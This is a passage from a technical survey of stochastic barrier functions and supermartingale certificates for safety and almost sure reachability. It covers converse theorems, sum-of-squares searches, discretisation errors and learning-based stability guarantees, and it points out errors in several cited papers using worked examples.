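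The comparison omits a term that arises from these crossings. Tanaka's formula, which describes how a random process behaves relative to a fixed level, gives this term as half the local time at θ, a measure of how much time the path spends near θ. As this term grows, U can rise above both h and θ, so U no longer bounds h from below.

Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, had already noticed that Clark's theorem contradicted other work, in which the state has a positive chance of leaving the safe set. They gave an example in which the recommended controller cancels the drift at the boundary, so only noise moves the state there.

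### Repairing the condition

Clark's paper also contains a theorem about reciprocal barrier functions, such as B = 1/h, which become infinite at the boundary. The theorem is correct, although its original proof used the same flawed induction. A different proof by So and colleagues uses Tanaka's formula to account for the local time.

Nishimura and Hoshino use a weaker condition, GB ≤ kB for some constant k. Under this condition, e^(−kt)B is a nonnegative supermartingale. If B starts at B0, then by Ville's inequality the chance that B reaches L by time t is at most e^(kt)B0/L. This bound tends to zero as L grows, so almost surely B stays finite and the state never reaches the boundary.

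To see what this demands of the controller, write m for the drift of h and s for the strength of its noise. For B = 1/h,

GB = −m/h² + s²/h³.

The second term comes from the noise and grows fastest near the boundary. So and colleagues derive a corrected condition for h from it,

m ≥ s²/h − h²α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Close to the boundary the last term is negligible, so the ratio of drift to squared noise, m/s², has to be at least about 1/h. The original condition allowed m to be slightly negative there.

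The corrected condition is sufficient, but it asks for about twice the necessary drift. Suppose

dh = (γ/h)dt + dW.

The distance of an n-dimensional Brownian motion from a fixed point follows exactly this equation with γ = (n − 1)/2. The threshold γ = ½ therefore corresponds to two dimensions, and the corrected condition, which requires γ to be about 1, corresponds to three.

The function h^(1−2γ) shows why ½ is the threshold, because its expected rate of change is zero:

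- If γ is above ½, the exponent is negative and the function becomes infinite at the boundary. By Ville's inequality, the chance that h ever falls from 1 to δ is at most δ^(2γ−1). For γ = 1 and δ = 0.01, this is 1%.
- If γ is below ½, the exponent is positive and the function is zero at the boundary. From h = 1, the chance of reaching 0 before a level R is 1 − 1/R^(1−2γ), which tends to one as R grows. The state almost surely reaches the boundary.
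- If γ is exactly ½, the function is constant and ln h takes its place. From h = 1, the chance of reaching δ before R is ln R/ln(R/δ). For fixed R this tends to zero as δ shrinks, so h never reaches zero. For fixed δ it tends to one as R grows, so h almost surely comes as close to zero as we like.

In their main text, So and colleagues say that h also stays bounded away from zero at γ = ½, but the theorem in their appendix gives the correct result.

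The gap between ½ and 1 comes from the choice of B. Near the boundary, B = −ln h also becomes infinite, and its expected rate of change is (½ − γ)/h². This is at most zero exactly when γ is at least ½.

Reciprocal barriers succeed because of how fast the actions they allow grow near the boundary, as So and colleagues show. Some earlier work attributed their success to the actions being unbounded, but that alone is not enough. With unit noise and drift 1/√h, the push away from the boundary becomes infinite as h approaches zero, but the state still has a positive chance of reaching it.

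### What the repair demands of actuators

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions*, compare the system dx/dt = x + u with its noisy version

dx = (x + u)dt + σdW,

where the safe set is x < 1 and h = 1 − x. Without noise, their reciprocal condition requires u ≤ h³ − x, so an action close to −1 is enough at the boundary. With noise, the condition becomes

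u ≤ h³ − x − σ²/h.

(Their paper has 2σ²/h because it omits the factor ½ in the generator.) For σ = 0.1, the extra push is 1 at h = 0.01, 10 at h = 0.001 and 100 at h = 0.0001. It grows without limit as h approaches zero, and no motor or brake can supply unlimited force. A digital controller also holds its action between samples, and during that time Gaussian noise can push the state across the boundary however far away it starts.

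The large actions are unnecessary if the noise fades at the boundary. An example is dh = −h dt + h dW. Setting B = 1/h gives GB = 2B, so Nishimura and Hoshino's condition holds with k = 2, and h stays positive forever even though the drift pulls it towards zero. The corrected condition of So and colleagues fails here for small h. However, noise proportional to the distance from the boundary is a special assumption. It does not hold for a drone approaching a wall in wind, for example, because the wind does not weaken as the drone gets closer.

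If the noise keeps its strength at the boundary and the actions are bounded, the designer has to accept a probability of staying safe below one. Wang and colleagues propose the condition Gh ≥ 0 as a compromise. If h never exceeds c, the system then stays safe for any length of time with probability at least h0/c. But on a bounded safe set with noise in every direction and bounded actions, the system is certain to leave eventually, so no h that is zero on the boundary can satisfy the condition throughout the set.

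A condition like Clark's still gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe for a finite time. If Gh ≥ −kh and h is at most c, the probability of staying safe until time T is at least (h0/c)e^(−kT). For Brownian motion between −1 and 1, the function h = cos(πx/2) satisfies this condition with k = π²/8. Starting from x = 0, the bound on the probability of staying inside for one unit of time is 29%, while the true probability is 37%.

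### When a barrier function must exist

A failed search for a barrier function is easier to interpret if a converse theorem guarantees that one exists whenever the system is safe. *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification* (Xue, 2024) proves such a theorem for discrete time and an infinite horizon. The state stays safe forever with probability at least p exactly when some nonnegative function V is at most 1 − p at the start, is at least 1 on unsafe states and has drift at most zero on safe states.

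To prove existence, Xue takes V(x) to be the probability that the system, started at x, ever leaves the safe set. At each safe state, V equals its expected value at the next step, so its drift is zero. For the system that moves from x to 0.5x + w, with the interval from −5 to 5 as the safe set, this V is 1 everywhere. So although the theorem is complete, the only probability of staying safe forever that it can certify for this system is zero.

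This V may also be discontinuous, which makes it hard to approximate with a polynomial or a network. For the related reach-avoid problem, *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue and Ong, 2026) proves that a lower semicontinuous certificate exists for a closed and bounded set of starts if the true reach-avoid probability is strictly above the required one at every start. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026) proves that the certificate can be continuous, and even polynomial, when the noise spreads the next state out enough. It is sufficient for the next state to have a probability density with the same upper bound at every current state.

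*Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-Like Conditions for Continuous-Time Finite-Horizon Safety Verification* (Xue, 2026) lets the barrier v(x, t) depend on the time remaining, t, as well as on the state, x. This removes the main weakness of a constant β, since a state near the boundary is less dangerous when little time is left. The barrier must be nonnegative when no time is left and at least 1 on the boundary at all times. Inside the safe set, its rate of increase in t must be at least its expected rate of change due to the motion of the state. Its value at the full horizon then bounds the chance of leaving.

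The exact exit probability satisfies all of these conditions except when no time is left. It then jumps from 0 inside the safe set to 1 on the boundary, which a smooth function cannot do. Xue avoids the jump by using the exit probability for a slightly longer time and adding a small term that grows with t. All the inequalities then hold with some margin, so a polynomial that closely approximates the modified function and its derivatives also satisfies them.

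The theorem guarantees a polynomial barrier whenever the true exit probability is strictly below the required limit from every starting state. It assumes a bounded safe set with a smooth boundary, a closed set of starting states inside it, and noise that acts in every direction. For Brownian motion that starts within 0.1 of the centre of the interval from −1 to 1, the highest probability of leaving the interval within one unit of time is about 63.4%. A polynomial barrier exists for a limit of 64%, but not for any limit below 63.3%. If the dynamics and the sets have polynomial descriptions, a sum-of-squares search finds a barrier at some finite degree, but nobody knows that degree in advance.

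## Certificates that exist whenever the goal is reached with certainty

Uniform decrease cannot certify controllers that reach their goal almost surely but take infinitely long on average. *Necessary and Sufficient Certificates for Almost Sure Reachability* (Rupak Majumdar, V. R. Sathiyanarayana and Sadegh Soudjani, 2024) gives a rule that covers such controllers using two functions. A drift function V shows that the state does not escape to infinity, and a variant function U shows that the state repeatedly has a chance to make progress towards the goal.

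### The drift and variant rule

Kordabad and colleagues restate the rule in their sum-of-squares paper for a fixed policy and a bounded open goal. V is nonnegative, tends to infinity as the state moves away from the origin, and has drift at most zero outside some closed and bounded set C. For every level r there are numbers H, δ > 0 and ε > 0 such that, at every state with V ≤ r,

- U is at most H;
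- if U is positive, it falls by at least δ in the next step with probability at least ε.

Every state with U ≤ 0 must belong to the goal. U may rise on average, as long as there is still a chance that it falls.

For the random walk with steps uniform between −1 and 1 and the goal |x| < 2, Kordabad and colleagues use V = |x| and U = |x| − 1. V has zero drift where |x| is above 1, because no step from there can cross the origin. Where V ≤ r, U is at most r − 1. At every state with U > 0, U falls by at least δ if the step points towards the origin and has length δ or more. This happens with probability (1 − δ)/2, which is ¼ for δ = ½. The states with U ≤ 0 are those with |x| ≤ 1, which lie inside the goal.

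Neither function is enough alone. If the state never moves, V = |x| has zero drift, but the system makes no progress. The variant condition alone is not enough for the system x + x²w, with w uniform between −1 and 1, which can escape to infinity. When |x| is at least 2, U = x² − 1 falls by at least δ with probability √(x² − δ)/x². This probability is positive on every bounded region, as the rule requires, but it is only about 10% at x = 10 and 0.1% at x = 1,000. If the state doubles its distance at every step, these probabilities have a finite sum, so U may never fall by δ.

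### Why the pair proves reachability

Suppose that C lies inside the goal, as it does for the random walk. Until the state reaches the goal, the values of V form a supermartingale, so by Ville's inequality the probability that V exceeds r before then is at most V0/r. While V stays at or below r, U is at most H. Let M be H/δ, rounded up. M consecutive falls of at least δ bring U to zero or below, so in every block of M steps, the state enters the goal or V exceeds r with probability at least ε^M. One of these almost surely happens eventually, so the state misses the goal with probability at most V0/r. Since r can be as large as we like, that probability is zero.

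The argument gives no useful estimate of the time. For the random walk with r = 1,000, M is 1,998 and ε^M is about 10⁻¹²⁰³.

The published statement also allows C to be larger than the goal, and then the rule is not sound. Consider

next x = 0.5x + w²,

where w is Gaussian with variance 1 and the goal is −2 < x < −1. A state that starts at 0 never becomes negative, so it never reaches the goal. Yet V = x² has drift 3 + x − 0.75x², which is negative outside the interval from −3 to 3. Let U be 0 in the goal, 3 at all other negative states and 1 + 1/(1 + x) for x ≥ 0. From a negative state outside the goal, the next state may be positive, which lowers U by at least 1. From x ≥ 0, the state may rise by at least 1, which lowers U a little. All the conditions hold, but the falls get smaller as x grows, and U never drops below 1 on these trajectories.

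The proof in the continuous-time paper by Kordabad and colleagues wrongly assumes that a state which does not escape to infinity must stay below some level of V forever. In the example, the state keeps returning from large values but eventually exceeds every level of V.

One easy repair is to require the drift to be at most zero at every state outside the goal, which is the condition the earlier argument used. Another is to let δ and ε depend on the level of U instead of V, so that they still apply after each fall. Kordabad and colleagues do both in their November 2026 paper on temporal specifications.

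### Why a pair always exists

For the converse, suppose the system reaches the goal almost surely from every state. Majumdar, Sathiyanarayana and Soudjani also assume the system is weak Feller, which means that the expected value of any bounded continuous function at the next state depends continuously on the current state. Nearby states therefore have similar distributions of next states. A closed loop with continuous dynamics and a tanh or ReLU network as its policy has this property, but one whose policy switches abruptly may lack it.

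We build V from escape probabilities. Let Wn(x) be the probability that the state, starting from x, gets to distance n or more from the origin before it reaches the goal. Outside the goal and within distance n, Wn equals its expected value at the next step, so its drift is zero. Further out, Wn equals 1, its maximum, so its drift cannot be positive. For each x, Wn(x) tends to zero as n grows, because almost every trajectory reaches the goal after finitely many steps and covers only a finite distance on the way. The weak Feller condition makes this convergence uniform on bounded regions. We can therefore choose radii n₁ < n₂ < … such that the escape probability for radius nᵢ is at most 2⁻ⁱ at all states within distance i of the origin, and define V as the sum of these escape probabilities. V is finite everywhere, and it tends to infinity with distance from the origin because at least k of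 its terms equal 1 beyond the k-th radius.

For the fair walk on the whole numbers with goal 0, Wn(x) is x/n up to n and 1 beyond it. With the radii 4, 16, 64 and so on, V is 1/3 at x = 1, 4/3 at x = 4 and 7/3 at x = 16. It grows by 1 each time x quadruples, and its drift is zero except at the radii, where it is negative.

U is built from layers around the goal. Layer 0 is the goal, and layer n + 1 is layer n plus all states from which the next state is in layer n with probability above 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. Every state is in some layer. If a state were in none, its next state would be in layer n with probability at most 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ for every n, so the probability that its next state is in any layer would be zero. The system would then almost surely stay outside the layers forever and never reach the goal, contradicting the assumption that it reaches the goal with certainty.

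Let U be the number of the first layer that contains the state. The weak Feller condition makes the layers open, so finitely many of them, say M, cover any closed and bounded region. On that region, U is at most M and falls by at least 1 with probability above 1/2ᴹ. For the fair walk, U is x + 1 outside the goal.

### Programs that make random choices

Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana proved a similar result for programs whose variables are rational numbers. Each random choice has finitely many outcomes, and at some points an opponent picks one of finitely many options. The drift of V must be at most zero whatever the opponent does, and U must show that every reachable state has a path to termination.

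For every program that terminates almost surely under all choices of the opponent, their completeness proof constructs functions that the language of arithmetic can express. This settled a question that had been open for about 40 years. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana also proved that an older rule by Annabelle McIver and others is complete, although its inventors had believed it was incomplete. That rule uses a single function as both V and U. For the fair walk, V = U = x works because it has zero drift and falls by 1 with probability ½. Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana still recommend separate functions, because U can then be an ordinary distance to termination, which is easier to understand.

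The proofs do not extend to programs that sample from continuous distributions. The 2024 rule for control systems allows such sampling, but it requires the weak Feller condition and does not specify which family of functions contains V and U.

### Computing pairs with sums of squares

Kordabad and colleagues (2025) use sum-of-squares methods to search for polynomial pairs. This requires polynomial dynamics and independent, zero-mean disturbances that have finite moments and can take every value in some ball around zero.

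Convex optimisation finds V directly. For U, the method picks a small ball of disturbances, |w|² ≤ ρ, and requires U to fall by a fixed δ for every disturbance in the ball, at every state with U > 0. The probability of the ball then serves as ε, which avoids computing the probability of a fall. The resulting constraints multiply the unknowns U and ρ by unknown auxiliary polynomials, so the program alternates between optimising the polynomials with U fixed and optimising U with the polynomials fixed. It shrinks ρ in each round and stops when all the margins are positive.

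This shortcut excludes many of the systems that motivated the rule. The ball contains w = 0, so U must also decrease when there is no noise, which means the system must reach the goal without noise. The random walk does not move without noise, so no U can satisfy the stricter condition for it, although |x| − 1 satisfies the original one.

Kordabad and colleagues test the method on two systems with two state variables, with the disc of radius 1 around the origin as the goal. The printed results show how much such certificates need an exact check afterwards. In one test the system is

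next x1 = 0.3x1 + 0.5x2³ + w1, next x2 = 0.8x2 + w2.

The system reaches the goal almost surely, but the printed U contains the term −0.02x1⁶ and is about −140 million at (50, 0), so U ≤ 0 holds at states far outside the goal.

In the other test the claim itself is false. If x1 is 0 it stays 0, and

next x2 = x2(0.955 − 0.0003x2² + 0.05w2),

with w2 between −0.5 and 0.5. From x2 = 100, the factor in brackets is between −2.07 and −2.02, so |x2| more than doubles, and it does so again at every later step whatever the noise. The simulated trajectories all started at distance 10, where nothing of the kind happens. The exact drift of the printed V contains x2¹⁸ with a positive coefficient of about 10⁻¹⁷, and the solver probably could not tell this number from zero. Kordabad and colleagues themselves warn that sum-of-squares programs can be numerically unstable.

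### Continuous time

In May 2026 Kordabad and colleagues adapted the rule to stochastic differential equations, partly because a time-stepped model can lose almost sure reachability. The infinitesimal generator replaces the one-step drift of V. Continuous time has no natural single step, so U must fall by δ with probability at least ε over some time window, whose length may depend on the level of V. They assume that the equation has a solution, its coefficients are bounded on bounded regions, the system is weak Feller, and the goal is open and bounded.

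Their main example is

dx = (4x − 4x³)dt + σdW, with σ² = 0.4.

Without noise, the state settles at −1 or at 1, depending on where it starts. The goal is a small interval around 1, which a state near −1 can reach only if the noise pushes it over the barrier at 0. With V = x², the expected rate of change is 8x² − 8x⁴ + 0.4, which is negative for |x| ≥ 2. U is an increasing function of the distance from 1.

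Here V has positive drift at some states outside the goal, for example near x = 0, so the faulty step in the proof matters. The conclusion is still correct, because the state keeps returning to the interval from −2 to 2, and from every point in that interval the probability of reaching the goal within one unit of time is at least some fixed positive number.

For polynomial equations, the paper also describes a sum-of-squares search in which V is a polynomial and U is built from the exponential of a polynomial.

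### Visiting a region infinitely often, or only finitely often

Almost sure reachability also helps prove more complicated properties. A reactivity property requires the state to visit a region A only finitely often or a region B infinitely often, or it combines several such requirements. Every ω-regular property takes this form once we add an automaton to the system.

*Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates* illustrates the method with a casino that lends money. A gambler starts with one dollar and bets one dollar at a time on a coin flip. The coin is fair while the gambler is solvent, but gives, say, a 45% chance of winning while the gambler is in debt. The claim is that the gambler eventually stays in debt forever.

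When the gambler owes n dollars, the chance of ever getting back to zero is (9/11)ⁿ, which is below 45% for n = 4. Let J be the set of debts of four dollars or more. The gambler almost surely reaches J from any state outside it. If m is the gambler's money, with debts counted as negative, the function m + 4 can serve as both V and U, because its drift is at most zero and it falls by 1 with probability at least ½. Each time the gambler is in J, the chance of never being solvent again is at least 55%, so the gambler is solvent only finitely often. Uniform decrease could not have proved this, because a solvent gambler takes infinitely long on average to fall into debt.

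The paper proves that, on any state space, such regions J exist for every reactivity property that holds almost surely. The method can also prove lower bounds on the probability of a reactivity property that are within any chosen tolerance of the true value. The concrete inequalities are complete only for countable state spaces, because the paper takes them from termination rules that are complete on such spaces.

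In November 2026 Kordabad and colleagues extended this to stochastic differential equations, whose state spaces are uncountable. Their reachability rule does not require an open goal or the weak Feller condition. It is complete for one starting state at a time, and the certificate holds on a region that contains that state but may omit others from which success is also certain. The coefficients must be locally Lipschitz and grow at most linearly, so the rule does not cover the double-well example, which has a cubic term.

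Tasks with a prescribed order of events need an extra step, because a noisy state can cross a boundary infinitely often in an arbitrarily short time. If "warm" means x ≥ 0, then once a Brownian path reaches 0, no change of label can be identified as the next one. Kordabad and colleagues use two thresholds, as a thermostat does. For example, the label might switch on at x ≥ 1 and off at x ≤ −1, so it changes only finitely often in any bounded time. They then apply the reactivity method to the sequence of switches.

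Another November 2026 paper by Kordabad and colleagues uses reachability certificates to bound the average cost per step over an infinite run. Older proofs need a growth condition that involves a limit over time. The paper's proof rule replaces this condition with a proof that an auxiliary Markov chain almost surely reaches its goal. The rule is sound for every countable chain, and complete if every state can reach every other and both the expected return times and the average absolute cost are finite.

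### Bounds that come as close as we like

For systems that succeed only with some probability, Henzinger and colleagues combined a proof that the system is certain to succeed if it stays inside a region with a bound on its chance of leaving. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, prove that a suitable region exists for every tolerance and every property that does not depend on any finite initial part of a trajectory. Trajectories that stay in this region forever have the property almost surely, and the probability of staying is within the tolerance of the true probability of the property. If the system has finitely many states, some region makes the two probabilities equal.

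In one example, a gambler wins one unit with probability 0.51, loses one with probability 0.49 and stops at zero. From 10 units, the chance of ruin is (49/51)¹⁰, or about 67.03%. Proving ruin within the region below 50 units gives a lower bound of 62%, and the regions below 100 and 200 units give 66% and 67.02%. No region gives the exact value. The gambler can reach any amount and still go broke, so any region with an upper limit excludes some trajectories that end in ruin. But if the region contains every amount, the gambler can keep getting richer and stay in it forever.

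### Decrease with high probability

Osinenko and Yaremenko also allow a small chance of failure. They start from a policy that stabilises the system with probability at least 1 − η, and construct a Lyapunov function that decreases with probability at least 1 − η instead of in expectation.

Neither kind of decrease implies the other. A function that goes from 4 to 5 with probability 0.7 and to 0 with probability 0.3 usually rises, even though its expected value falls to 3.5. Conversely, suppose each step halves the state x with probability 0.9 and multiplies it by 1,024 with probability 0.1. Then |x| falls with probability 0.9 at every step, but its base-2 logarithm grows by 0.1 per step on average, so |x| almost surely goes to infinity.

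Even when the controller works, there may also be no function that decreases with high probability at every step. In the fair walk that stops at 0, each step from a positive state goes up or down with probability ½, so V can fall with probability above ½ only if it falls in both directions. That would require V(2) < V(1) for the step up from 1 and V(1) < V(2) for the step down from 2, which is impossible.

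Osinenko and Yaremenko assume more than convergence with high probability. The policy must have what they call tractable convergence certificates, which are bounds on the convergence with a suitable parametrisation. The reward is an elementary construction without martingales. (They also remark that convergence in mean implies almost sure convergence, which the earlier example of recurring faults disproves.)

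### When no policy is the best one

A system can have policies that succeed with probability as close to one as we like, but no policy that succeeds with certainty. For example, suppose a system starts at stage 1, and at stage n the controller can either wait, which leads to stage n + 1, or stop. Stopping succeeds with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ and otherwise ends in permanent failure.

A controller that stops at stage 10 succeeds with probability 99.90%, and one that stops at stage 20 succeeds with probability 99.9999%. A controller that waits forever never succeeds. Random choices do not make success certain either, because every stage at which the controller might stop adds some chance of failure.

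For every probability below one, there is a certificate that the controller reaches the goal with at least that probability. For 99.9%, the certificate uses the policy that stops at stage 10 and a function V that equals 1/1,024 at stages 1 to 10, 1 after failure and 0 after success. Under this policy, the expected change in V at each step is zero, so the chance of failure is at most 1/1,024. Counting the remaining steps shows that the controller does stop.

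No pair of drift and variant functions can prove that the goal is reached with certainty, whatever the policy. If the policy may stop at some stage, it may end in failure, where the variant U can never fall again. If the policy always waits, the drift function V would have to tend to infinity as n grows but never increase, which is impossible.

The example also shows that a reasonable rule, always choosing the action with the highest expected value, can fail. At every stage, the probability of success can be brought as close to 1 as desired, so the value is 1. Waiting keeps it at 1, while stopping at stage n lowers it to 1 − 1/2ⁿ. A controller following this rule therefore waits forever and succeeds with probability zero.

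*Concurrent Reachability Games* studies games in which two players move at the same time, and distinguishes success with probability one from the weaker guarantee of success with probabilities arbitrarily close to one. With a single controller and finitely many states and actions, some policy always attains the highest probability of reaching the goal. For such systems, Chatterjee, Weininger and colleagues (2025) compute certificates for reachability probabilities with standard algorithms and little extra work.

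### From existence to search

A completeness theorem guarantees that a certificate exists but doesn't provide a way to find it. The V in the proof is a sum of probabilities of escaping before reaching the goal, and the layers of U depend on which states can reach the goal and how likely each step is. Computing these functions is usually as hard as answering the original question. The escape probabilities for the fair walk are exactly x/n, but nobody has such formulas for a closed loop with a neural policy.

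Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana rule out any algorithm that finds a certificate for every program that terminates almost surely, because termination is undecidable. Even checking a proposed pair can require proving statements of arithmetic that no algorithm can decide in general. A practical search has to fix a template for the certificate, so it can miss certificates that exist.

Searching for a policy along with V and U is harder, because at each state outside the goal the same action must keep V from rising on average and give U the required chance of falling. In a sum-of-squares search, the unknown policy would also appear inside the unknown polynomials V and U, which would remove the convexity that makes V easy to find.

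In 2025, Kordabad and colleagues left control synthesis to future work, including the question of when a suitable policy exists. Their three 2026 papers, on continuous time, temporal properties and average costs, give no synthesis method because all three analyse systems without a control input. Abate and colleagues search for a polynomial policy and a certificate at the same time, and obtain probability bounds for several systems with infinitely many states. But their certificates are not drift and variant pairs, and their search is complete only if a certificate of the kind they use exists.

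## When the certified model differs from the real system

A certificate's inequalities involve the next state, so the proof covers only the dynamics and noise the designer modeled. A real robot may move continuously while the model advances in discrete steps, or it may drive onto a wet floor that the model leaves out. Sometimes there is no model, or the sensors do not show which state the robot is in.

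### A time step that overshoots

The double-well system from the previous section, dx = (4x − 4x³)dt + σdW with σ² = 0.4, almost surely reaches its goal around x = 1. To use a discrete-time certificate, a designer first has to turn the equation into a one-step update. The simplest choice is the Euler method, which keeps the present velocity for a whole time step Δt:

next x = x + (4x − 4x³)Δt + √(0.4Δt)·w,

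where w is Gaussian with variance 1. Kordabad and colleagues show that this update can destroy almost sure reachability. Without noise, it multiplies x by 1 + 4Δt(1 − x²). This factor is −2 or less once |x| is at least √(1 + 3/(4Δt)), which is about 8.7 for Δt = 0.01. Beyond that point, every step at least doubles the distance from 0.

At x = 9, the real system moves towards 0 at a speed of 2,880 and slows down on the way. The Euler step keeps the initial speed for 0.01 units of time, so the state moves by 28.8 and lands at −19.8. The next two steps take it to about 290 and then to about −974,000. The noise has a standard deviation of only 0.063 per step, far too little to stop this. So the model does not reach the goal with probability 1, and no sound rule can certify that it does. V = x², which works as a drift function for the real system, rises from 81 to 392 in the model's first step.

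A smaller time step moves the threshold outwards, to about 87 for Δt = 0.0001, but does not remove it. Since Gaussian noise can carry the state past any threshold, the model has some chance of diverging even from x = −1. For Δt = 0.01, however, getting from there past −8.7 in one step takes a disturbance of more than 120 standard deviations, so the problem would not show up in simulations. Kordabad and colleagues themselves use Euler steps to draw sample paths for another example.

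More careful schemes can avoid the overshoot. The "tamed" Euler method divides the velocity's contribution to each step by one plus the size of that contribution, so the velocity moves the state by less than 1 per step. From x = 9, the state moves to about 8.03. But the update is then no longer a polynomial, which rules out a sum-of-squares search.

Kordabad and colleagues instead apply the continuous-time drift and variant rule to the equation itself. For the goal 0.8 < x < 1.2, their variant function is

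U = (1 − e^(−λζ))/λ, with ζ = (x − 1)² − 0.01,

for any λ above 52.5. U falls on average wherever it is positive, which a person can verify by algebra. At x = −1, however, it is within 10⁻⁹² of its upper limit 1/λ, so a program with ordinary floating-point numbers would see a constant function there. The proof also assumes that the policy reacts continuously. A digital controller that holds its action between samples gives a different closed loop, which needs its own proof.

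### A change in one part of the state space

Suppose a designer has a reach-avoid supermartingale V for some probability p, and the dynamics then change in a known region but in an unknown way, for example because water spills on part of the floor. Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025) work out in *VeRecycle* how much of the guarantee remains.

The conditions on V at the initial and unsafe states do not involve the dynamics, so they still hold. The decrease condition at a state depends only on the step that starts there. It therefore still holds at every state outside the changed region, even if the next state may lie inside it. Within the region the drift of V is unknown. But V only has to decrease where it is below 1/(1 − p), so the designer can lower p until the whole region is at or above that level. If m is the lowest value of V in the region and m is at least 1, the remaining guarantee is

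min(p, 1 − 1/m).

In effect, the new guarantee counts entering the region as a failure. Lutz and colleagues prove that no higher probability satisfies the conditions for this V under every possible change, because the change might freeze the state in place, and V would then never decrease. (Ville's inequality can still prove more if V starts below 1, since the chance of reaching m is at most V0/m.)

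In an example from Lutz and colleagues, a robot is guaranteed to move safely from room 4 to room 5 of a nine-room warehouse with a probability of at least 88%. An obstacle in room 2 lowers the guarantee to 70%, so the lowest value of V in room 2 must be about 3.3. The obstacle is not in the robot's way, and the true probability may hardly have changed. But the RASM conditions force V to be high only at unsafe states, so training can leave it low in rooms the robot does not need to enter. Lutz and colleagues call such certificates loose.

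Finding m requires no training. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound on V over small boxes that cover the region. If this underestimates m, the guarantee is still valid but more conservative.

The experiments cover nine policies, each for one move between neighbouring rooms, and seven rooms that might change. For comparison, the team treated the changed room as unsafe and trained a new certificate from scratch, which took about 15 minutes per task. VeRecycle needed three orders of magnitude less computation. Two of the nine policies had tight certificates, with low values only in the start and target rooms. For these, VeRecycle proved 65% on average, compared with 53% for new certificates and 64% for certificates retrained from the old ones.

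The method is most useful when a robot can choose between routes. A trip across the warehouse uses several policies in turn, and the guarantee for the trip is the product of the guarantees for each policy. After a change in room 2, the guarantee for the original route falls to zero, but a shortest-path algorithm finds another route with a guarantee of 0.88 × 0.84 × 0.75 × 0.62, or about 34%. Over all seven changes, the guarantee for the whole trip averaged 38% with VeRecycle, 42% with retraining from the old certificates, and 20% with new certificates. VeRecycle did worst when the changed room was next to the target, where it gave 24% and retraining gave 40%, because both ways into the target room then had loose certificates.

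The designer has to know where the dynamics have changed. A worn motor changes them everywhere, including at the initial states, where V is at most 1, so no guarantee remains. Almost sure reachability from every state is no longer guaranteed after any unknown change outside the goal, because the change might create a trap.

### Learning without a model

Model-free reinforcement learning improves a policy from observed transitions, without a formula for the dynamics. The verifier in the learner–verifier loop cannot work from transitions alone, because it needs that formula to bound the drift at points between the states it checks.

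Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Control with Probabilistic Stability Guarantee*, replace the inequality at every state by a single inequality for the average over visited states. Let c be the squared distance from the goal, capped at some value C. The team runs the policy M times for T steps each and checks that the average of

V(next state) − V(state) + αc(state)

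is at most −ε, for some positive α and ε. Their theorem states that if T is also large enough, the expected squared distance tends to zero, with a confidence that approaches one as M grows.

The theorem's conditions contradict each other. When we add up the changes in V along a run, everything cancels except the last value minus the first. If V never exceeds B, the average decrease is therefore at most B/T, and so is ε. But the requirement on T amounts to

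ε ≥ (B + αC)/T^(1−γ),

where γ is a constant between 0 and 1 that describes how fast the distribution of the state settles. The right-hand side is always larger than B/T, so no data can satisfy both conditions, however long the runs are.

Han and colleagues assume that the distribution of the state settles to a stationary one. V then no longer changes on average, so the inequality for infinitely long runs implies that the average of c is exactly zero. Without further assumptions, finitely many noisy runs are not enough to distinguish this from a very small positive average, even with better constants.

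That leaves an algorithm that works in simulation, the classical method REINFORCE with an extra penalty on the value of V at the end of each run. On a simulated cart balancing a pole, it held both the cart and the pole steady from the starting positions shown, while ordinary REINFORCE did not settle the cart's position and left the pole oscillating. Training used 20 runs of 250 steps per update, but with the published settings the theorem would require runs of at least 150,000 steps.

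Gill and Constantiescu (2025), in *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning*, address the burden of collecting data. Transitions recorded under an earlier policy show how V changed under that policy, which may differ from how it would change under the present policy π. Gill and Constantiescu therefore train a function V(x, u) of both state and action. For a recorded step from x to x′ under action u, they penalise V unless V(x′, π(x′)) is lower than V(x, u) by a set margin. The outcome of taking action u in state x does not depend on which policy chose u, so old data remain usable. The policy's training loss includes the same penalty.

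This method learned faster than four other algorithms on a simulated pendulum, tested with ten random seeds. Its function also violated the decrease condition least often along the simulated trajectories, though violations still occurred. A second version followed a reference path more accurately than two competitors on a simulated quadrotor with 13 state variables.

These are observations of stable behaviour, and Gill and Constantiescu write that their method still lacks theoretical support. They suggest testing for stability by checking that the loss without the margin is zero, but the function that is zero everywhere passes this test under every policy, including bad ones. Training with the margin excludes that function, though zero loss on recorded transitions still leaves all other states unchecked.

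### Falling back on a known policy

A working policy can replace the model in the proof. Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024), in *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)*, assume that the designer has a policy that brings the system to the goal from any starting state, perhaps at a high cost. A learning agent tries to lower that cost. Its critic is a function with trainable weights that estimates the remaining cost after a given action in a given state.

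At each step, the agent looks for critic weights that put the value of the current state and action at least ν below the last accepted value, for a fixed ν > 0, and between two fixed multiples of the squared distance from the origin. If the agent finds such weights, it accepts them and uses the critic to choose the action. Otherwise it keeps the old weights and takes the known policy's action.

Since accepted values cannot be negative, an agent that starts with the value Q0 accepts at most Q0/ν updates. After the last accepted update, the known policy acts at every step and brings the state to the goal. This proof requires neither a model of the dynamics nor accurate cost estimates from the critic.

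Yaremenko, Dobriborsci and colleagues (2024), in *A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees*, extend the method to noisy systems. Their theorem states that if the known policy reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − η from every state, for some η below 1, then so does the learning agent. For a policy that depends only on the current state, this assumption is stronger than it looks, because it implies success with probability one. A run that fails would have to pass through states from which failure is nearly certain, and the assumption excludes such states. (The published proof treats the last accepted update as if the agent could recognise it at the time, but for these policies the conclusion is correct.)

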